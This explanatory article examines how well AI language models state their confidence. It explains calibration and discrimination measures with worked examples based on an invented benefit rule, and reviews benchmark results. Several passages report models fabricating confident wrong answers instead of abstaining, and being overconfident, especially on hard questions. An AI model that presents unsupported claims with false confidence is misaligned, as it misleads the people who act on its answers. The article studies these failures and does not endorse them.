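# Can AI systems state uncertainty and competing interpretations reliably?

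## What a well-calibrated answer is

A well-calibrated answer is worded to show how likely it is to be right and, where the question is open, why it is open. Anyone who acts on an answer from a large language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to text, needs this information. Companies, hospitals, schools and public bodies now use such models to inform the people they serve, and some of the answers are wrong. Wrong answers are hard to spot because they can be as fluent and sound as confident as correct ones, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

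### How a language model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it and starts again. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model through a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. This stage rewards likely text, which is often true. When a user asks about a benefit that hardly appears in the training material, the model can still complete "the limit is ... days" with a number typical of such rules.

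The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two common ways of rewarding good outputs in the further training that follows. With human feedback, rewards depend on people's preferences, so a model can learn to sound confident if people prefer confident answers. Verifiable rewards, which suit mathematics and computer code, depend on whether the answer is correct.

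Many systems use retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. This ties the answer to particular pages, but if the search returns only one of two conflicting pages, the retrieved text won't show the conflict. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. This has greatly improved results in fields where someone can check each step, but reasoning cannot supply a local rule that is in neither the training text nor the retrieved passages. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, still listed false statements among the failures of leading systems.

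### Calibration and the terms around it

Stated confidence is the probability or phrase of doubt that a model writes alongside its answer, such as "80% sure", "probably" or "I think". Numbers are easier to check than phrases. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people used or understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

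Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single one, since even a well-calibrated model gets one in five of its 80% answers wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration is a more realistic goal than making only true statements, because some outcomes are uncertain for everyone and a model works from limited information. The usual failure is overconfidence, in which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. The eleven models they tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

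Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Suppose that two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A attaches "80% sure" to every answer. System B writes "95% sure" on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and "20% sure" on the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But an official with time to check only 20 answers can check System B's doubtful ones and catch 16 of its 20 errors, while checking 20 of System A's answers at random would catch about four. System B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a quality called discrimination, which System A lacks. A system can also have discrimination without calibration. If it writes "99%" on its good answers and "90%" on its bad ones, it ranks them correctly, but nobody should believe the percentages.

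Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a specific false statement that a model produces without support and presents as fact. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which chatbots fabricated answers when abstaining would have been better. The Columbia Journalism Review gave the chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies, and never declined to answer. Newer systems may do better on the same task. Abstention also has a drawback, since a system that declines every question helps nobody, even though it makes no errors.

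### An invented benefit rule

In this made-up example, a government pays residents a winter heating allowance. Residents lose it if a "temporary absence" from home lasts too long. The limit is 28 days on one official page and 42 days on another, and neither page defines "temporary absence". A resident who was away for 35 days asks an AI assistant whether the allowance will stop.

The conflict matters here because 35 days falls between the two limits, so the resident would lose the money under one page's rule and lose nothing under the other's. For a resident who was away for 20 days, the conflict would make no difference, and an answer could include that fact.

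### Four reasons for doubt

Doubt about an answer can have different causes, and they call for different replies. The table applies four of them to the invented allowance.

| Reason for doubt | Question about the invented allowance | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | How much does the allowance pay this winter? (No document at hand gives the amount.) | Decline, name what is missing, or look it up |
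| The outcome is unpredictable | Will my payment arrive before 20 December? | Give a probability, and the record behind it |
| The sources or the wording allow several answers | Does an absence of 35 days end my allowance? | Set out the readings and what follows from each |
| People disagree about values | Should people who spend the winter abroad receive the allowance? | Present the positions and the reasons for them |

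Statisticians usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge and shrinks with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise and remains despite more study. These categories adequately cover the first two rows of the table, but *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in language models, considers them too crude for these systems. For example, when a request is ambiguous, more training cannot tell a model which of two meanings the user intended, but asking the user one question can settle it.

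The simplest case is missing knowledge, where someone knows the fact and the system should look it up or admit that it doesn't know. An unpredictable outcome is different because nobody knows it yet. Michael and colleagues built a test of this kind, in which models are told only a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The models guess the age at which the person will die, then state the probability that the guess is within a set number of years. Even the best possible guesses would fall within that range only 56.8% of the time on average. A model should state a probability here because declining to answer would leave out what mortality tables do show, and giving only an age would hide how widely ages at death vary.

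A question can have several possible answers because of its wording, the rule it concerns or the source documents. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a quiz question about the actor Walter Matthau's "first movie", which could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. The paper pairs this kind of ambiguity with a clarifying question, and gaps in knowledge with retrieval. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists conflicting and outdated material in training data as a source of uncertainty, so a conflict like the one between 28 and 42 days can affect an answer even when the system retrieves nothing.

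Experiments support keeping these causes apart. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) added clarification to questions on which models had shown uncertainty. The uncertainty fell sharply where ambiguity had caused it and hardly changed where the model lacked knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) introduced 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one so vague that the only sensible reply was to ask what the user meant. It scored how well various confidence measures ranked good replies above bad ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. Stated confidence scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions, 0.26 on those with several acceptable answers, and 0.42 when vague questions were mixed in among the clear ones.

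The drops had opposite causes. When a question had many acceptable answers, the measures counted harmless variety as ignorance. When a question was vague, the models almost never asked for clarification and instead picked one meaning and answered with apparent confidence. The five models in the main experiment, including GPT-4.1, were not step-by-step reasoning models, but a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same pattern of decline. A benefits office therefore cannot tell from a single confidence figure whether to search for another document or ask the resident a question.

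The office also can't rely on asking the model which it is, because models judge the source of their own doubt poorly, according to *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025). They tend to class the question as ambiguous and seldom report that they lack the ability to answer. This seems inconsistent with the models that never asked for clarification, but the tasks differ. A model may attribute its doubt to the question when it has to name a reason, yet show no doubt when it simply answers.

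The technical classifications above cover knowledge, chance and wording, but not disagreement about values. Two people can agree on every fact about the invented allowance, including its cost and who claims it, and still disagree about whether a resident who spends winters abroad ought to have it. More evidence may narrow that dispute without ending it. A probability would be meaningless here because there is no outcome to check it against. Some developers have written rules for such questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In an update to that document, it said the models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists a separate rule on presenting perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum.

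### A bad answer and a good one

Here is a bad answer to the resident who was away for 35 days. The rule and the reply are both invented.

> You will keep your winter allowance. A temporary absence of up to 42 days does not affect it, so your 35 days are within the limit. This assistant can make mistakes. Please check important information.

This answer may turn out to be true, if 42 days is the limit that the office applies. It is still a bad answer. It takes one page's figure and leaves out the other, so the resident has no reason to make the telephone call that would settle the matter. It also treats "temporary absence" as if everyone knew what the phrase covers. A good answer, equally invented, might run like this:

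> I can't tell you whether you will keep the allowance, because two official pages give different limits and I found nothing that shows which one applies. Your 35 days away would end the allowance if the limit is 28 days, but not if it is 42. Neither page explains what counts as a "temporary absence", so the reason you were away may matter too, for example if you were in hospital. I suggest asking the benefits office, mentioning both pages, and requesting a written reply. Until you hear back, it is safer not to count on the money.

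The good answer states both limits without hedging, because the pages contain them, and works out the consequence of each. It expresses doubt only about which limit applies and what the phrase means. It gives no percentage. "60% likely to keep it" would sound more exact, but no record of past decisions supports that figure. A probability would be worth adding if the office had published how it decided earlier cases of 35 days.

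A refusal would also fail the resident. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) marks both overconfident answers and refusals as violations. When a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, the Spec rejects the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" and approves a reply that names that condition as the typical cause, mentions what can bring it on, and says when to see a doctor. When a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, the Spec also rejects a reply that only disclaims any licence to advise.

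### Why a standing disclaimer is not calibration

The warning at the end of the bad answer does not make it well calibrated, because the same warning would have appeared under a correct answer. In the Model Spec, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's general disclaimer as "independent of model responses". If a system puts "can make mistakes" under all 100 of its answers, the 80 right ones and the 20 wrong ones carry the same label, so the label has no discrimination. It also has no level, because it is equally true of a system that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs in every second answer.

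Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, with or without the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and the students gave the advice little weight anyway, so the warning had little trust to reduce. People who trust a government chatbot more than these students trusted ChatGPT might react differently.

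Blanchard and colleagues reviewed a wider set of studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one of those studies, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic and estimation problems. Three measures, including a permanent disclaimer, reduced excessive reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. A label that is the same on every answer would be expected to lower trust in good and bad answers alike. More specific information worked better in a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, where people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where the system tended to fail. For the invented allowance, such a notice would warn that official pages give different limits for time away from home.

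## Scoring stated confidence, and how current models score

A test of stated confidence has four steps: choose questions, ask the system for an answer and a probability, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the probabilities with the marks. The last step is simple arithmetic, so a misleading score is more likely to come from the questions or the marking.

### Running the test

The test questions should resemble those the system will face, because good calibration on one kind of question often doesn't carry over to another. An office testing an assistant on the invented heating allowance would use enquiries in residents' own wording and have experienced staff write the correct answers before the test. It would also need a rule for scoring cases such as the 35-day absence, where two official pages disagree. If the answer key lists only "42 days", a system that correctly reports the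 conflict counts as wrong.

The tester then adds an instruction to each question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by asking for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Stated confidence is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), so two testers can get different scores from the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also say that the test combines whether the model has any internal sign that it may be wrong with whether it puts that sign into words accurately. Researchers can also estimate confidence from repeated answers or internal probabilities, but a resident sees only the text.

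Answers to multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems are easy to mark, but the paragraphs an assistant usually writes are much harder, because one might contain five true claims and one false one. The scores below need a single verdict of right or wrong for each answer, so they don't show which claims were true.

Testers must also decide how to treat refusals and unusable replies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each one as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would inflate the scores of models that decline hard questions. Michael and colleagues left out replies they could not score, including 54 in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". This followed their preregistered scoring plan, but it excluded some of the models' plainest expressions of doubt.

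### Four measures

In the formulas below, p is the stated probability that an answer is right, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- **Overconfidence** = average of p − average of y. A negative result means underconfidence.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** = the sum, over groups of answers with similar confidence, of (share of all answers in the group) × |average p in the group − average y in the group|. The bars mean that the gap counts as positive in either direction.
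- **Brier score** = average of (p − y)². Lower is better.
- **AUROC** = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overconfidence score. A system that is 10 points overconfident on half its answers and 10 points underconfident on the other half has a score of zero. These errors show up in ECE if the two halves fall into different groups. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it doesn't change if a model raises them all by the same amount.

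The Brier score depends on both the level and the order of stated confidence. It is also a "proper scoring rule": honest probabilities earn the best expected score, which for Brier is the lowest. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Stating 70% or 90% gives 0.17, and stating 100% gives 0.20.

### A worked example

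Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Average confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The system got 72 answers right, so overconfidence is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. The larger group has a gap of 0.10 and the smaller group has none, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

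The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all 100 answers, divided by 100. At 90% confidence, each of the 48 right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, each of the 24 right answers adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 0.48 + 9.72 + 3.84 + 5.76 = 19.8, so the score is 0.198. Nearly half of it comes from the 12 wrong answers given at 90% confidence.

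AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 48 × 16 = 768 of them. The two are tied in 960 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 480. The AUROC is therefore (768 + 480) ÷ 2,016 = 0.62, only modestly better than chance.

Now compare a system with the same 72 right answers that attaches "72% sure" to all 100.

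| Measure | Two levels of confidence | Always 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.06 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Like the earlier system that wrote "80% sure" beside every answer, the constant system is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that ECE is always zero when a system's confidence is constant and equal to its overall accuracy. An office might plan to send out answers above a confidence threshold automatically and pass the rest to staff. With the constant system, it would send out every answer or none, whatever threshold it chose.

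The Brier score can be split to show where each system loses points. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate term

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its accuracy, 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006. Discrimination measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall 72%, which gives 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. The base-rate term is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The score is therefore 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. If the office relabelled every "90%" as "80%", the calibration error would fall to zero and the score would improve to 0.192. That kind of relabelling can't help the constant system, because all its answers carry the same label.

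The base-rate term also limits comparisons between tests. It depends only on the share of answers that are right, and is largest when that share is half. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty therefore differ even when the systems judge their own answers equally well.

### Sampling error and the choice of groups

The 80% accuracy of the larger group comes from only 60 answers. Its standard error, the typical distance between a measured share and the share in an endless run of similar questions, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60) = 0.052, or about 5 points. The true figure could plausibly be between 70% and 90%. If it were 90%, only one or two in 100 tests would produce 48 or fewer correct answers, so the overconfidence is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Halving the standard error would take 240 answers at that level of confidence.

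Chance tends to raise ECE, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated system that gave 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, just by chance. An ECE of 0.06 from 100 questions is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than it looks.

The result also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If 30 of the 40 answers at 60% in the example were right instead, the system would be 10 points overconfident in one group and 15 points underconfident in the other, for an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. But if all 100 answers were put in a single group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 78%, for an ECE of zero. Splitting groups can raise the measured ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Very fine groups hold few answers each, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance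 get larger.

Published results show the same sensitivity to grouping. On ConfidenceBench, with ten groups of equal width, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.086. The gap was wider on a smoothed version of the measure, which has no hard borders between groups, with scores of 0.059 and 0.115. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups. An ECE is hard to interpret without the grouping and the number of questions.

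### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that models could not have met them in training. There are 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over on a table. Mathematical questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for such things as the fifth word of a chapter in a well-known novel. "Unknowable" questions concern facts that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

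The table shows selected results. The last column, calculated here from each accuracy figure, is the Brier score the model would have got with the same accuracy if it had stated that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
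| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated confidence was informative. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence levels, and its confidence was visibly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched Opus's Brier score by getting more answers right, though its stated confidence contributed less to the score. At the bottom of the ranking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

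Five of the 15 models scored worse than the "random baseline" of 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. A model can score worse than this and still be perfectly calibrated and far more accurate, since one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21. A fairer comparison is the score each model would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. Of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better than that, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, and a user would have done better to ignore its stated confidence entirely.

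The human comparison rests on one volunteer, who answered the questions once, with internet access and one minute for each. The two leading models beat this person by 0.002, which is less than their own scores varied between runs (0.006 and 0.012). The volunteer's accuracy in the four categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) averages 66%, which does not match the reported overall accuracy of 70.5%. The result is compatible with models judging their own answers about as well as a careful person does, but one tester is too few to establish this.

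On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence, as the prompt had told them to do when guessing, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. That should not happen if the facts were out of reach and the four options equally plausible, so some options were presumably easier to rule out than the test's design intended. The models then count as underconfident, although a person who saw them admit to guessing would hardly object. The penalty is small. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 0.2625 if it states 25% and 0.24 if it states 40%.

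Copyright refusals also affect the calibration scores, because each refusal counted as a guess at 25%. Most refusals came on word-lookup questions, often because OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, refused 18.7% of all questions.

Newer and larger models generally did better. In Anthropic's Opus series, the Brier score fell from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6, and the Sonnet series also improved at each step. With more computation spent on reasoning, GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but did slightly worse at the high one, with 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the newest of Google's models in the test, had the worst score of all, so a buyer cannot assume that a recent small model is as well calibrated as larger models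 in the same family.

None of this transfers directly to a benefits office, because residents do not give an assistant four options, one of which must be right, and most do not word their questions like puzzles.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues' averages of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy combine tests on which the models behaved very differently. The table shows two OpenAI models from the study, the ordinary chat model GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length before answering. All the tests came from existing collections.

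| Test | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | o3: accuracy | o3: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| True-or-false general knowledge | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| School science | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 14 points underconfident on reading comprehension. It was 6 points more confident on the puzzles, even though its accuracy was 57 points lower. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this pattern in people in 1977, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. Difficulty depends on who is answering, however. The logic puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them.

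The most likely explanation, for both people and models, is that difficulty directly affects accuracy, while confidence is a noisy signal that only partly follows accuracy. A system that always states 80% confidence is 40 points overconfident on a test where it gets 40% right, and 15 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. A system whose confidence responds a little to difficulty will show the same pattern in weaker form. A finding that a model is 9 points overconfident therefore depends partly on the questions, and an easier mix would have reduced the figure or turned it into underconfidence.

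Models that did well on ConfidenceBench do much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects. Scale AI, which publishes the test's leaderboard, reports both accuracy and a calibration error based on stated confidence. This is a root-mean-square error, so large gaps between confidence and accuracy count for more than they do in ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures from 18 February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly, with an error of 46. Gemini's error would have been 54 if it had claimed complete certainty on every question, so its stated confidence gave little warning of its mistakes.

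Some of that error may come from mistakes in the exam's answer key. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with high confidence is scored as overconfident. But faulty answers in two subjects could hardly account for an error of 46 or 50 points across the whole exam. On ConfidenceBench, the same two models had errors of 0.069 and 0.086, or 7 and 9 points. The two measures are not identical, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Good calibration on questions of ordinary difficulty does not guarantee good calibration on hard ones, where a public service most needs warning that an answer may be wrong.

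Michael and colleagues also tested whether models could doubt an answer attributed to them. They gave each model a question, a short passage and an answer described as the model's own, and asked only for the probability that the answer was correct. About half the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average probability of 96%, although 52% of the answers were correct, while o3 gave 54%. Describing the answers as the model's own may have raised the stated confidence. In other work described by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models trained to follow instructions were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. An assistant asked to check its own earlier reply may therefore be too confident in it.

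### LifeEval, where the true probability is known

Law puzzles and school science differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them cannot prove that difficulty causes the change. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. In one question, the model must guess within 5 years the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25. Other versions use a range of 1, 10 or 20 years either side of the guess. Widening the range makes the question easier without changing anything else.

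In most tests, each answer is simply right or wrong, and the tester needs many answers to estimate a probability. Forecasting tests must also wait for events. LifeEval avoids both problems by using the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the probability of dying at each age. If the model guesses age k with a range of r years, the true probability of success is

P = sum over every age i from k − r to k + r of Sᵢ × qᵢ

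where Sᵢ is the probability that someone who has reached the starting age lives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability of dying at age i after reaching it. The tester can compare this number directly with the stated confidence, question by question.

With a range of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The hard-easy effect appears when only the difficulty changes. The models lowered their confidence on hard questions, but by much too little.

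Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The difference came from their stated confidence, which averaged 53.5% for reasoning models and 66.5% for chat models. Their guesses at the age of death were about equally good, with an average chance of success of 54.2% for reasoning models and 52.8% for chat models. Across questions, stated confidence correlated with true probability at 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Anthropic model in the study, barely lowered its confidence on harder questions, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty.

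Both groups had instructions to reason before answering, so writing out a few steps is not enough to produce the difference. But the groups also differ in size, age and maker, and the gap between the weakest reasoning model (Claude Sonnet 4, with an ECE of 0.063) and the best chat model (GPT-4o, with 0.085) is small.

The models may also have recalled probabilities from the life tables, which are public, instead of judging them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every response for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 22% of responses overall, but in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. These three models had three of the four lowest ECEs. Among responses without such evidence, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, but only 35 to 45 questions remained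 for each of those three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7's results are better evidence, because 692 of its 751 responses showed no sign of the tables and its ECE on them was 0.037. Reasoning models probably have an advantage here, but its size is uncertain.

Most models also favoured round numbers. Multiples of 5 made up 91% of the confidence figures from chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models. Readers should not treat a stated 85% as distinct from 80% or 90%.

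### What is published for the models of autumn 2026

All the models in these two studies have successors, for which developers rarely publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents include results from dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none covers calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, several generations earlier, did. Most of the tests already have right and wrong answers, so to measure calibration, developers would only need to ask the model for a probability as well.

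The factual accuracy section of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a test called AA-Omniscience, but gives no Brier score, ECE or other measure of stated confidence. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also gives no calibration score. It reports that, in conversations users had flagged for mistakes, the model makes errors substantially less often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not show whether the remaining errors come with a warning, so a public body that wants to know this about either model should plan to run its own test.

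In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), independent researchers Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers removed eight problems that someone had already solved and five with faulty wording. A computer proof checker confirmed the solutions.

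On the remaining 87 open problems, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. It solved nine, or 10.3%. The probabilities were poor forecasts, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem 50%. Their order was more useful. AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the problems the model rated most likely, without trusting the percentages themselves.

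This result probably exaggerates the overconfidence users would see elsewhere. The model chose problems to which it had given high estimates, which tends to select ones it overrates. It was also predicting whether it would succeed, which differs from stating confidence in an answer it had already written. When it failed, it generally reported partial progress rather than claiming a proof. The AUROC is based on only nine successes and ranges from 0.660 to 0.718 depending on which problems are included.

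## Other ways to obtain a confidence estimate

Asking a model for a percentage is easy, but the percentages tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three small reasoning models answered mathematics problems and stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They gave high percentages for wrong answers as well as right ones. A public body can also estimate confidence from the phrases in the answer, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing text.

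| Estimate | How it works | Access and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Ask for a figure from 0 to 100 | Text only; almost free | Bunches at a few high values |
| Phrase of doubt | Read the hedges in the answer | Text only; almost free | The same phrase means different things in different subjects |
| Probability of the words | Average the probabilities of the pieces of text in the answer | Output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold; almost free | Doubt about wording looks like doubt about facts |
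| Agreement among answers | Ask repeatedly and compare the meanings | Text only; about ten times the price of one answer, and the comparisons cost extra | Misses an error that every answer repeats |
| Internal activity | Train a small program to predict correctness from the model's internal numbers | The weights, and questions with known answers; cheap once trained | Can fail on new kinds of question |

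### Probabilities of the words

Software can score an answer by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text in it. This score separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights, on trivia questions. The score had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the model's stated confidence.

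The level of the score is much less reliable than its ranking of answers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of confidence estimate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71 but an ECE of 0.69.

Part of the trouble is that a model can word the same fact in several ways. If it is confident that the invented heating allowance has a 28-day limit, it might write "28 days", "four weeks" or "no more than 28 days". The probability is split among the three versions, so each one looks less certain than the fact itself.

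### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the same question ten times, leaving the usual randomness in the choice of words switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised program can check. "28 days" and "four weeks" go into one group.
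3. Work out the share p of each group. The standard version uses the model's output probabilities. A simpler version counts the answers in each group, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat.

Suppose an assistant gives the limit for the invented allowance as 28 days in six answers, 42 days in three and 4 days in one. The entropy is then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. H would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and would reach its maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

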